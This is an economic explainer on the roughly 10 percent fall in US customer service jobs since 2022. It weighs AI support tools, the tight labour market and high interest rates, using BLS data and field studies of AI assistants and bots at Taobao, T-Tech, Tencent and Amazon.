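# Why service and help-desk jobs have been cut since 2023: AI tools, the tight labour market and economic conditions

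## The jobs, the headcounts and the economy of 2022 to 2026

Customer service representatives answer customers' questions and complaints by phone, chat, email or in person. Help-desk workers solve technical problems for people who use computers. About 3.3 million US employees, roughly one in fifty, held these jobs in May 2025. Both jobs involve finding answers to problems that people describe in ordinary language. That made them early targets for companies selling chatbots that run on large language models, the kind of software behind OpenAI's ChatGPT.

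US employers had about 10 percent fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than in May 2022, and explanations for the fall compete. AI tools may have taken over part of the work. Firms that could not find enough staff in the very tight labour market of 2022 may have automated instead. Alternatively, high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have led firms to cut jobs regardless of what AI tools could do. Accounts of AI job losses often include help-desk workers too, but their numbers rose over the same three years.

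### What the workers do

Most of the figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which classifies jobs by the work done, whatever the employer's industry. *Customer Service Representatives*, a page of the bureau's career handbook, lists typical duties such as taking orders and payments, changing accounts, processing returns, handling complaints, and passing hard cases to a supervisor. Retailers employ 15 percent of these workers, the insurance industry 12 percent, and business support services, which include contract call centres, 8 percent. Most entrants need a high school diploma and two to four weeks of training. The median wage in May 2025 was $21.53 an hour, against $24.51 for all occupations.

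BLS classifies help-desk workers as "computer user support specialists". According to its *Computer Support Specialists*, they diagnose faults, talk users through fixes, install software, train people on it, and set up or repair equipment. Computer systems design firms employ about a fifth of them, and schools and colleges 12 percent. They typically need some college courses, and their median wage in May 2025 was $29.74 an hour. A chatbot can explain how to reset a password, but no text-based tool can do the physical parts of the job, such as replacing a broken laptop.

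The official definition of a customer service representative excludes people whose main duty is technical support. A call-centre worker who helps callers restart their routers should therefore count as a help-desk worker, even if the employer calls the job "customer service".

### The headcounts

BLS surveys employers and publishes a count of jobs in each occupation for May of every year. The customer service figures for the first two years come from its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. The latest figures, for May 2025, come from its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

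| May | Customer service representatives | Change on year | Help-desk workers | Change on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,879,840 | | 696,830 | |
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | −0.7% | 689,700 | −1.0% |
| 2024 | 2,725,930 | −4.6% | 697,210 | +1.1% |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | −4.8% | 717,190 | +2.9% |

Customer service lost 284,090 jobs in three years, 93 percent of them after May 2023. The first year's drop of 21,130 is about the size of the survey's sampling error (0.7 percent of the 2022 count, or some 20,000 jobs), so there may have been no real decline that year.

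In that first year, customer service jobs fell from 291,470 to 269,120 in business support services and from 213,490 to 188,580 in general merchandise stores. Together, these two industries lost about 47,000 jobs, more than twice the loss for the whole occupation, so employers elsewhere must have added some. The number of these jobs at insurers barely changed. The industry figures are noisier than the national one, but they suggest that the early losses fell on contract call centres and big stores.

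Help-desk employment did not fall in this way. BLS counted 696,830 of these workers in May 2022, and the companion sheet in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 689,700. The count was back to its May 2022 level in May 2024 and 20,360 above it by May 2025. Individual companies certainly cut help-desk staff, and the count can't show how many help-desk jobs there would have been without AI, but help-desk work had not collapsed nationally by May 2025.

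The median wage of customer service representatives rose 19 percent in the three years, from $18.16 an hour, while that of help-desk workers rose 7 percent. A shortage of workers would produce a rise like that, but so would cutting the worst-paid jobs, because the median of the remaining jobs rises even if nobody gets a raise. General merchandise stores, which cut early, paid their representatives an average of $16.30 an hour in 2022, compared with $19.80 across the occupation.

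The count covers only employees in the United States, so it falls if a bank moves its phone support to a contractor in Manila but stays the same if the contractor is in Texas.

### Why the turning points are blurred

The survey is poorly suited to showing when a change happened. BLS built the May 2025 estimate from six rounds of questionnaires, running from November 2022 to May 2025, each sent to between 186,000 and 189,000 workplaces. The bureau updates each workplace's total employment from unemployment insurance records, but the mix of occupations comes from answers that may be two and a half years old. Two consecutive May estimates also share four of their six rounds.

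The published figures can make a sudden cut look like a gradual decline over three years. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, loses 12 of them at once in the summer of 2023, and stays at 88. If all six rounds count equally (a simplification of the bureau's method), the published figure is 100 for May 2023, 96 for May 2024, 92 for May 2025 and 88 for May 2026.

The actual customer service series is flat to May 2023 and then falls by nearly 5 percent twice. Either a sudden drop or a steady decline would look like this after pooling. The flat stretch is also weak evidence, because four of the six rounds behind the May 2023 figure date from May 2022 or earlier. A decline that began in the autumn of 2022, before any company could have put ChatGPT to work, would hardly have shown up yet. If employment was still falling in 2025, the true number in May 2025 was probably below 2,595,750.

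For these reasons BLS has cautioned that it does not design the published estimates for comparisons over time, and *OEWS Wages*, a guide to the same survey from California's Employment Development Department, discourages such comparisons. However, nobody has a better annual count of these occupations, and a 10 percent fall is far larger than the sampling error. The size of the fall is fairly reliable, but its date is much less certain.

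A second survey helps a little with the date. Government interviewers also ask households every month what work people do, and FRED's *Employed full time*, a series in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives yearly averages for full-time customer service representatives:

| Year | Full-time customer service representatives |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,863,000 |
| 2022 | 2,097,000 |
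| 2023 | 2,157,000 |
| 2024 | 1,936,000 |
| 2025 | 1,928,000 |

These averages are not pooled over three years. They peak in 2023, fall 10 percent in one year and then stay level, which is closer to the sudden cut in the example than to a gradual decline. Part of that drop may be noise, because the household survey has a much smaller sample than the employer survey and the series omits part-timers. Together, the two surveys put the break between mid-2023 and the end of 2024.

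### What the bureau projects for 2035

In August 2026, BLS projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall 5 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 2,666,000 to 2,524,100. The starting figure is higher than the survey's because the projections also count the self-employed and some other workers. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that over the same decade total employment will grow 3.5 percent, while office and administrative jobs as a group will shrink 4 percent. A 5 percent fall is mild for a declining occupation. The 30 occupations in BLS's *Fastest declining occupations* have projected declines ranging from 14 percent to 34 percent, the latter for word processors and typists, and neither customer service nor help-desk work is on the list.

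The bureau projected that help-desk jobs would fall 4 percent from 2024 to 2034, from 729,500 to 702,500, and gave automated troubleshooting tools such as chatbots as the reason. CareerFitter's *Computer Support Specialist*, a page on a careers website, quotes a newer projection of a 3.5 percent fall from 2025 to 2035 and credits it to the bureau's tables. In the first year of the older projection, the survey count instead rose by almost 20,000.

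Customer service lost 130,180 jobs in the year to May 2025, yet BLS expects it to lose only 141,800 in the whole of the following decade. The bureau's method explains much of the gap. BLS assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, does not try to predict booms and recessions, and adjusts for new technology only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. It calls the alternative, guessing how much faster AI will raise productivity in each industry, "highly speculative". BLS is right to discount the recent losses if they were mostly a reaction to high borrowing costs, but its figure is far too small if they were the start of automation. Because the projection does not depend on what caused those losses, it is not evidence for either explanation.

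### How an occupation shrinks without layoffs

The loss of 130,180 customer service jobs in the year to May 2025 need not have involved any dismissals. People leave the occupation all the time for other work, for retirement, or to look after children. BLS expects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives over the coming decade, all of them to replace people who left, because the occupation is shrinking. At that rate, employers could have produced the whole decline by leaving about 45 percent of vacancies unfilled.

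In a call centre with 100 staff, about 11 people would leave the occupation in a year at the national rate. If the manager hires 6 replacements, the centre ends the year with 95 staff, a 5 percent cut made without severance payments or a public announcement. Economists call this attrition. The 289,500 is a projected annual average for 2025 to 2035, not a count for 2024 to 2025, so the 45 percent is only a rough guide. The 289,500 also leaves out workers who quit one call centre to join another, so if anything it understates how easily a single employer can cut staff this way.

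Help-desk workers leave their occupation less often. O*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends*, which also gives national projections, lists 40,800 openings a year for 729,500 jobs, or between 5 and 6 percent of the total. Attrition can still shrink the occupation, but more slowly.

Attrition leaves little trace in layoff announcements or in the reasons employers give for cuts, because companies seldom explain why they left a vacancy unfilled. Headcount also looks the same whether a manager stops hiring because a chatbot answers the easy questions, because no one applied, or because head office froze the budget, so it can't show which explanation is right.

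### The economy and the tools, by date

Between 2022 and 2025 the labour market, the cost of borrowing and the available software all changed at the same time. Economists usually measure labour-market tightness, meaning how scarce workers are, by the number of job openings per unemployed person. The federal funds rate is the interest rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, steers this rate to raise or lower borrowing costs throughout the economy.

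| Date | Unemployment | Openings per unemployed person | Federal funds target range | AI tools new since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 3.6% | about 1.9 | 0.75–1.00% | |
| November 2022 | 3.6% | about 1.8 | 3.75–4.00% | ChatGPT (30 November) |
| May 2023 | about 3.6% | about 1.5 | 5.00–5.25% | GPT-4, and paid access for software developers to OpenAI's chat models (both March 2023) |
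| May 2024 | 4.0% | about 1.2 | 5.25–5.50% | Intercom's customer service bot Fin (July 2023), ChatGPT Enterprise (August 2023), Microsoft 365 Copilot (November 2023) |
| May 2025 | 4.2% | about 1.1 | 4.25–4.50% | Salesforce's Agentforce, for building customer service agents (October 2024) |
| December 2025 | 4.4% | below 1 | 3.50–3.75% | GPT-5 (August 2025) |

Unemployment hardly moved for much of this time. The rate stayed between 4.0 and 4.2 percent from May 2024 to May 2025, according to Jefferson County Post's *Payroll employment increases by 139,000 in May; unemployment rate unchanged at 4.2%*, a reprint of the bureau's monthly jobs report. Openings per unemployed person changed much more, falling from almost two to about one. By that measure, the worker shortage peaked before customer service employment began to fall. The shortage could therefore explain the cuts only with a delay,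 for example if firms ordered software in 2022 and needed fewer people once it was running in 2024.

Very few companies could have replaced representatives with a large language model before the summer of 2023. ChatGPT was a consumer website for its first three months, and products that a support department could buy and connect to its own records came later. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to their peak in July 2023, the month of Fin's general release, and held them there until September 2024. The first business tools and the most expensive credit in over twenty years therefore arrived as headcount began to fall, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects.

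BLS takes about a year to publish each headcount, and the May 2025 figures came out on May 15, 2026. The series therefore does not yet include any effects of AI tools or the labour market on these occupations in 2026.

### Exposure scores and fair comparisons

Because the timing of the cuts doesn't establish their cause, researchers compare occupations. Most start with an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. They judge whether AI could help substantially with each task in a job, then add up the results. A job in which AI could help with six of ten equally important tasks scores about 0.6. On a widely used scale from Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), help-desk workers score 0.61, according to CareerFitter, while the median score among 923 jobs is 0.36.

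A high score means that AI could affect the work, whether or not any employer uses it. Some newer measures try to account for actual use. Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk* describes "observed exposure", a measure that gives more weight to tasks people already hand over to AI at work. Customer service ranks near the top on it. In August 2026 BLS published its own ranking. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the bureau combined three estimates of what AI could do with two records of what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for, then sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Customer service representatives are in the top group, along with web developers, whose numbers BLS expects to grow by nearly 4 percent. The categories do not separate work that AI takes over from work that it helps a person do faster.

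Studies can also disagree because they use different scores for AI exposure, so *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, ran its tests on five measures from four research papers. A correlation between exposure and job losses proves little by itself. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* points out that most studies of this kind cannot isolate AI from other changes in the economy.

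Researchers usually try to separate the effect of AI from other causes with a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change in the exposed group and subtracts the change in a similar group that AI barely touches. For example, suppose there are 1,000 clerks who answer routine calls and 1,000 who work at a front desk, where AI is little use. Two years after the tools arrive, 900 call clerks and 960 front-desk clerks remain. The loss of 40 front-desk clerks is taken to reflect whatever affected both groups, such as a slowdown. The estimated effect of AI is then (900 − 1,000) − (960 − 1,000) = −60 jobs, or 6 percent of the exposed group. A simple before-and-after count would attribute all 100 lost call-clerk jobs to AI.

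The calculation is valid only if employment in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. Researchers check this with a placebo test, which runs the same comparison on years before the technology existed. If employment fell by 5 percent among call clerks and 1 percent among front-desk clerks between 2017 and 2019, there was already a 4-point gap before such tools were on sale, and most of the later 6-point gap probably continues an old trend. A placebo gap near zero would make the 6 points far more believable as an effect of AI, though it would not rule out a new shock that hit call clerks harder for another reason, such as greater sensitivity to interest rates.

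The size of the decline in customer service jobs can depend heavily on the comparison group. In the year to May 2025, customer service employment fell 4.8 percent while all employment rose 0.8 percent, a gap of 5.6 points. The gap with help-desk workers is 7.6 points, but they also have a high exposure score, so they make a bad control group. Totals for groups of occupations can also be misleading. BLS had earlier identified 18 occupations where it thought it reasonable to expect an effect from AI. Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, reported that their combined employment fell only 0.2 percent that year. Without medical secretaries, employment in the other 17 fell 1.6 percent. Medical secretaries had gained 130,850 jobs as health care expanded, almost exactly the number that customer service lost.

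## The case that AI tools are replacing service workers

People who blame AI for the fall in customer service jobs argue that the work suits large language models. Requests reach a support centre as text or speech, which the models can handle, and many of the requests are alike. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that exchanges, returns, refunds, repairs and shipping fees account for 56.5 percent of customer service chats on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. Most of the answers also exist in writing already. Taobao's agents, for example, search a library of prepared replies and standard procedures.

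Support centres also record their conversations, which gives software training material. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) describe a support conversation as a series of pattern-matching problems. When a customer can't log in, the agent has to guess the most likely cause, remember what usually fixes it, and ask about the caps lock key without embarrassing the customer. A language model can learn to do this from recorded chats marked as solved or unsolved, whereas older programs needed a programmer to write every rule in advance.

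Such software can answer customers directly and pass on only the requests it fails to resolve (deflection), or it can suggest replies to human agents, who then handle more requests per hour. Either way, a company needs fewer agents for the same number of requests. It may not have to dismiss anyone, because turnover is high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave each year, and that each departure costs the employer $10,000 to $20,000. A company that leaves these jobs unfilled saves the cost of replacing people as well as their wages.

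### How many agents a support centre needs

How many jobs a tool could remove depends on how much work it takes away from people. Managers can estimate the staff they need with a simple formula:

agents needed = (contacts × share reaching a human × handling time) ÷ (hours per agent × share of time occupied)

A contact is one call, chat or email. Agents are occupied while they deal with a customer, and they spend the rest of their paid time waiting for the next one.

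Suppose human agents at a contact centre handle all of its million contacts a year, at 10 minutes each. That is about 166,700 hours of work. An agent who works 1,700 hours a year and is occupied for 80 percent of them spends 1,360 hours on contacts, so the centre needs about 122 agents. If an AI assistant lets each agent handle 15 percent more contacts per hour, the centre needs about 107.

Suppose the centre buys a bot instead, and the bot deflects 20 percent of contacts. The bot will mostly resolve the easy ones, so the average handling time for the rest rises, say to 11.5 minutes. The remaining work is 800,000 × 11.5 = 9.2 million minutes, which requires about 113 agents. The bot has removed a fifth of the contacts but only 8 percent of the work, because the deflected contacts would have taken only 4 minutes each. A deflection rate therefore overstates the labour saved whenever the bot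 takes the easy requests. With both tools, the centre would need about 98 agents.

Customers who come back can undo much of the saving in staff. If a quarter of the 200,000 deflected customers return to a human agent, and each then takes 11.5 minutes, the centre needs back 7 of the 10 agents the bot had replaced.

### Assistants that help human agents

In the first large study of generative AI in a workplace, Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined 5,172 agents at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small US firms. The agents answered technical questions by chat. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models suggested replies and linked to relevant documentation, which agents could ignore. The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT. Agents got it at different times because only two people ran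 the training and the budget covered a limited number of licences. This allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to make a difference-in-differences comparison of agents with and without the assistant.

Agents had resolved an average of 1.97 problems an hour, and the assistant raised that by 0.30, or 15 percent. In the first version of the paper, in 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain at nearly 14 percent. The average chat had taken 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes, or 8.5 percent, shorter. The rest of the gain came mostly from agents handling more chats at the same time. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

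Managers decided when each agent was trained, so the agents who got the assistant early may have differed from the others. However, the company had run a small randomized pilot, and the 22 agents who received the assistant in the pilot improved about as much as those in the wider rollout.

The gains went mostly to weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. This matters a great deal for staffing if 60 percent of agents leave every year, because a centre with that much turnover always has many beginners.

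Advocates of the AI explanation rely heavily on this study, but it did not measure the occupation that shrank. The agents' main duty was technical support, so BLS would probably class those in the United States as help-desk workers. The other 89 percent worked abroad, mainly in the Philippines, so the US headcount does not include them.

Ni and colleagues tested a similar assistant on ordinary customer service and found a much smaller effect. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave it to 2,895 of 5,940 Taobao agents, chosen at random. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access identified the problem 7.9 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter. Customers rated them slightly higher and were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

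One reason for the small effect is that agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using one in every chat would have made chats 4.1 percent shorter, still far below 15 percent. The type of work probably explains more. The software company's agents spent much of their 43 minutes finding out what was wrong. On Taobao an average chat lasted less than 8 minutes, and identifying the problem took 36 seconds of it. Much of the remaining time goes on steps that better wording cannot shorten, such as waiting for a seller to approve a refund. The small effect is more striking because all the Taobao agents had been in the job for less than a year, and beginners gained the most at the software company.

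The effect also varied widely between agents. Ni and colleagues ranked them by their customer ratings before the experiment. Among the lowest-rated fifth, access to the assistant made chats 5.7 percent shorter and raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of the top fifth fell by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back. The top agents who used the assistant spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly. On this evidence, a company could save some labour by giving the assistant to its lowest-rated agents but would gain nothing by giving it to its top-rated ones.

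### Software that handles requests alone

AI assistants still need a person in every conversation, so a bot that works alone could in principle save far more labour. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied such a system on Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly divided 647 workers into two groups for 17 days. One group answered every chat themselves. In the other, software handled chats about standardized problems, while workers supervised it, took over when it failed, and answered all other chats.

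Only 5.8 percent of chats were standardized enough for the software. It handled 11,069 of them under supervision and finished 35 percent of those without human help. At that rate, handling all eligible chats would let it finish about 2 percent of Taobao's total on its own. This would be in addition to any problems resolved by an older rule-based chatbot, which customers had already used before these chats began.

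The chats that the software finished alone were about 48 percent shorter than similar chats with a human. (Wang and colleagues report log differences as percentages; the figures here are converted to actual percentages.) Customers served only by the software came back no more often than others, so it seems to have solved their problems about as well, but they rated the service 0.86 points lower.

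The software's failures did more harm when they annoyed customers. When a request was beyond the software, the whole chat took 21 percent longer than a human-only chat, with no loss in ratings. When a monitoring program called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated, the chat took 50 percent longer, ratings fell by 0.93 points, and the share of customers who came back rose by 6 percentage points. Workers also put less effort into these chats. The chat lengths include the customer's time with the software, so they do not measure how much extra work the supervisors had.

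*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, at the Russian technology company T-Tech, that automated far more. The company first recorded what its human operators typed and clicked, and trained a small language model to predict their next step. Operators then accepted or corrected the model's suggestions for a while. T-Tech used those decisions to train a second model that estimates how likely a proposed step is to be right. The software carries out an important step by itself only if this estimate is high enough, and otherwise hands the case to an operator. T-Tech can set this up for a new type of request in about two weeks.

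In a week-long test with about 15,500 customers in each group, the software completed 45 percent of sessions without an operator, including some in which the customer stopped replying. Operators' working time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, or 39 percent. Other operators, who did not know which sessions were automated, rated the solutions about equal in quality. If each customer had one session, operators spent about 253 seconds on each remaining session, 11 percent more than the old average. This makes it plausible that the remaining contacts are 15 percent longer, as the example above assumes.

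T-Tech's second test is a better guide than the 39 percent to what language models added at US companies, because many large companies already had phone menus and scripted bots in 2022. The test compared the new software with an older scripted bot, using 77,000 customers in each group over 32 days. Operators' time per customer fell from 125 to 105 seconds, or 16 percent.

Training on T-Tech's own records mattered more than the size of the model. A small model trained on those records chose the same type of step as the operators 79 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model that Borovkov and colleagues tried without that training, did so 48 percent of the time. Even the trained model was much better at procedures than at conversation. Operators accepted 87 percent of its proposed clicks but only 51 percent of its proposed messages.

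Low running costs give managers a reason to try a bot even if it often fails. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports a trial from May to September 2026 that randomly assigned visitors on 20 shopping, travel and service websites to an AI sales agent or the site's own human staff. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26 percent bought something or became a sales lead with the AI agent, compared with 11.20 percent with the humans. Each AI conversation cost 1.8 percent as much as a human one. If a human chat costs $5, an AI chat costs 9 cents, so a bot covers its running costs by fully resolving one chat in fifty, provided that its failures do not lengthen the chats that humans handle. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes the agent, and selling is easier to automate than handling an angry complaint, so the result is weak evidence on quality in customer service. Even if the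 AI's true cost were several times higher, the cost gap would still be wide enough to matter.

### IT help desks

The 15 percent gain at the software company is the best evidence on technical support, although the agents there served outside customers. Two recent reports cover support for a company's own staff.

*SiriusHelper* (2026) describes an assistant for users of the Chinese company Tencent's data-processing platform. It reads error logs, searches the company's guides and past cases, and proposes a fix. Over seven days, 33.5 percent of queries ended without a support ticket, which is a formal request for help from a human engineer. Tencent launched the assistant in September 2025, and by January 2026 ticket volume was about 20.8 percent lower than expected from the growth in use. That before-and-after comparison had no control group, and some people who didn't open a ticket may have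 given up or asked a colleague.

*VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Amazon of a program that runs on the employee's own computer. The program checks components such as memory and the network connection, looks up similar past cases, and carries out repairs, asking permission for riskier ones. In ten weeks on 100 computers it handled 153 problems, and Ahuja and colleagues matched 60 of these to older cases that human support staff had solved. The program typically reached a diagnosis in 36.5 seconds. They estimated that human staff took at least 2.7 minutes, but this assumes that a tenth of each 26.5-minute contact was active work.

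The main figure is an automated estimate that employees could have resolved 82 percent of the matched cases without the help desk. It does not measure how many calls were avoided, and confidence in the estimate was high for only 39 percent of the cases. The matched cases were also probably easier than average, because they resembled problems that had already been solved.

These results show that software can do part of a help desk's work, but neither report measures staffing. US employers had about 20,000 more help-desk workers in May 2025 than in May 2022. An advocate of the AI explanation can reasonably reply that the tools for internal help desks came later, as Tencent's did, and that someone still has to replace broken laptops. But then the case for AI job losses up to 2025 depends on customer service alone.

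### When faster service means fewer jobs

The experiments measured work per agent, not how many people a company employs. Applying their results to the centre with 122 agents gives the number of jobs the company could cut if contacts stay at a million and it uses the whole gain to reduce staff.

| Study | Change | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Assistant makes chats 1.1% shorter | 121 |
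| Wang and colleagues | Software finishes about 2% of chats alone | 120 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Assistant raises problems solved per hour by 15% | 107 |
| Borovkov and colleagues, against an older bot | Operators' time per customer falls 16% | 103 |
| Borovkov and colleagues, against humans only | Operators' time per customer falls 39% | 75 |

Whether AI tools explain the job cuts depends on which tools companies bought and how widely they used them, because the measured gains differ so much. The number of customer service representatives fell by nearly 10 percent in three years. A tool that raises output by 15 percent cuts the staff needed by 13 percent, so it could explain the whole fall only if about three-quarters of representatives worked with such a tool by May 2025. The share would be about three-fifths with T-Tech's 16 percent time saving and about a quarter with its 39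 percent saving. Gains as small as Taobao's could not explain the whole fall even if every company had the tools.

These shares assume that the number of contacts did not change. If contacts grow by 15 percent, the centre with the 15 percent assistant needs all 122 agents again. Growth can hide a real saving. At Tencent, ticket volume rose by 24.1 percent in 2025 and the assistant then cut tickets by 20.8 percent, which left the number only about 2 percent below where it began (1.241 × 0.792 = 0.983). Cheaper service may also bring in more requests, as the economist Torsten Slok argues in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026).

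A company can also choose not to cut staff. If the example centre keeps all 122 agents after buying the assistant, they are busy about 70 percent of the time instead of 80, and customers wait less. Borovkov and colleagues write that T-Tech built its software to serve a growing number of customers, not to reduce headcount. Salesforce cut 4,000 of its 9,000 support jobs and gave part of the work to AI agents.

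Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their study did not measure total employment. The assistant helps beginners most, which could lead companies to hire more of them or could be a step towards replacing them. It also made new agents less likely to quit, which gives managers fewer chances to cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. Payroll records show that employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since late 2022. This fits replacement better than increased hiring of beginners, though other causes could also explain the decline.

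Company surveys show little evidence of large job losses from AI so far. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 5 percent of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, 80 percent of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. However, these surveys cover whole companies, so a bank that cut call-centre staff and hired as many programmers could report no change in headcount.

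The same brief reports that human resources executives see the effect of AI mainly in jobs that companies decide not to fill. This fits the explanation that AI is reducing service jobs mostly through attrition. However, the Census Bureau estimated in 2026 that only about 20 percent of firms used AI, far below three-quarters. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Census survey counts a corner shop and a national insurer equally, and large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to use AI.

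## The case that a shortage of workers pushed firms to automate

Companies began to blame job cuts on AI in the spring of 2023. US unemployment was then 3.4 percent, the lowest since 1969, and restaurants, hotels and care homes could not fill their vacancies. One explanation is that the tight labour market of 2021 to 2023 led firms to use AI to cut customer service jobs, because software that does part of a worker's job is worth more to an employer when workers are scarce and expensive.

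### The shortage in low-paid work

In May 2023 there were still about 1.5 job openings for every unemployed person. A July 2023 outlook listed in *Research*, the Burning Glass Institute's publications catalogue, ranks the labour market among the tightest on record. The strain was greatest in low-paid work. Dube (2023) showed that the rise in the share of workers quitting their jobs was concentrated in low-wage sectors.

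Pay also rose fastest at the bottom. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) tracked inflation-adjusted hourly pay in the government's monthly household survey. Pay at the 10th percentile, the wage that a tenth of workers earn less than, rose 7.8 percent between January 2020 and June 2023. Pay jumped at every level in the spring of 2020, partly because many low-paid people lost their jobs and were no longer counted. Over the next three years it held steady at the 10th percentile but fell by about 6 percentage points at the median and 8 at the 90th percentile. The changes since 2020 reversed about a third of the previous four decades' increase in the gap between the top and the bottom.

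Autor and colleagues attribute the narrowing of the pay gap to competition between employers. In ordinary times an employer can pay less than its rivals and keep most of its staff, because changing jobs takes effort and better offers are rare. When every restaurant in town is hiring, staff at the worst-paying one leave. Two findings support this account. Pay at the bottom rose more, relative to the rest, in states with tighter labour markets, and the narrowing came entirely from people who changed employers. Minimum wage laws do not explain it, because pay at the bottom caught up at least as much in the 21 states that had no minimum above the federal one.

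Employers of low-paid workers therefore had to offer higher pay and replace people more often. Contact centres lose about 60 percent of their agents a year, and each departure costs perhaps $15,000, which comes to $9,000 a year per job. If a tight market pushed turnover to 70 percent, the cost would rise to $10,500. The extra $1,500 equals a 4 percent raise for a representative on the 2022 median wage.

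These higher costs outlasted the shortage. Dube found in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* that low-paid workers had kept most of their relative gains up to November 2025, although their pay barely grew in real terms that year. A firm that began looking for ways to save on low-paid labour in 2022 still had a reason to do so in 2025.

### How job cuts and low unemployment coexist

The US lost 130,180 customer service jobs in the year to May 2025, less than 0.1 percent of total employment, while employers added about 1.2 million jobs overall. Even if every lost job had meant a dismissal, and nobody dismissed had found other work, the unemployment rate would have been less than 0.1 percentage points higher. The unemployment rate therefore does not help show whether software displaced these workers.

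Office work as a whole employs enough people for a decline to matter more. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to the report, white-collar employment also fell while other employment grew, losing about 700,000 jobs after April 2023 as the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. Had it kept growing at its 2005–2019 rate, it would have reached 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million.

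The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the baseline. Another estimate, in Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy*, puts it at 2.3 million across finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. That estimate extends the hiring pattern of 2010 to 2019, a decade without a recession, whereas the 2005–2019 path includes the losses of 2008 and 2009. Whatever the baseline, employment in these industries had fallen 1.9 percent since its peak in November 2022, while other private employment had grown 4.1 percent.

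The Burning Glass researchers say employers never hired most of the missing workers. A decline of this kind need not raise the unemployment rate, which counts only people who are out of work and looking for it. If an insurer leaves a call-centre vacancy open and the person who would have filled it goes to work in a hospital, the number of representatives falls but unemployment doesn't rise. People who are starting out bear the burden. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed across the broader economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a similar pattern in payroll records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers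 was stable.

A worker shortage and job cuts can occur together if they affect different jobs. In a March 2026 presentation, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, described a labour market with a shortage of blue-collar workers, an unemployment rate that was not high, and AI that was starting to eliminate office jobs (Levanon, 2026). A September 2026 *Wall Street Journal* headline, which appears in the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*, called the job market for Americans without degrees one of the best in years.

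None of this shows that the shortage caused the cuts, and one account of the decline in office work starts with too many workers rather than too few. According to Axios, companies seem to have realized in 2023 that they had hired too many people in the boom of 2021 and 2022. They cut staff, then streamlined their work in 2023 and 2024 to cope with fewer people, and found that they could keep cutting. AI savings, or the expectation of them, came in 2025 and 2026. In this account, the tight labour market matters only because it encouraged the earlier over-hiring.

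### Where former representatives can go

Low unemployment does not mean that displaced representatives end up in equally good jobs. Official headcounts cannot show whether they do, because they don't track individual workers. Moving into medical secretary work is probably the best case. That work also involves phones, records and upset people, and the number of medical secretaries grew by about as much as customer service shrank. Care work is easier to enter but pays less. In May 2024 the median wage for home health and personal care aides was $16.78 an hour, according to BLS, compared with $20.59 for customer service representatives. A representative who moved from one median to the other would take a 19 percent pay cut.

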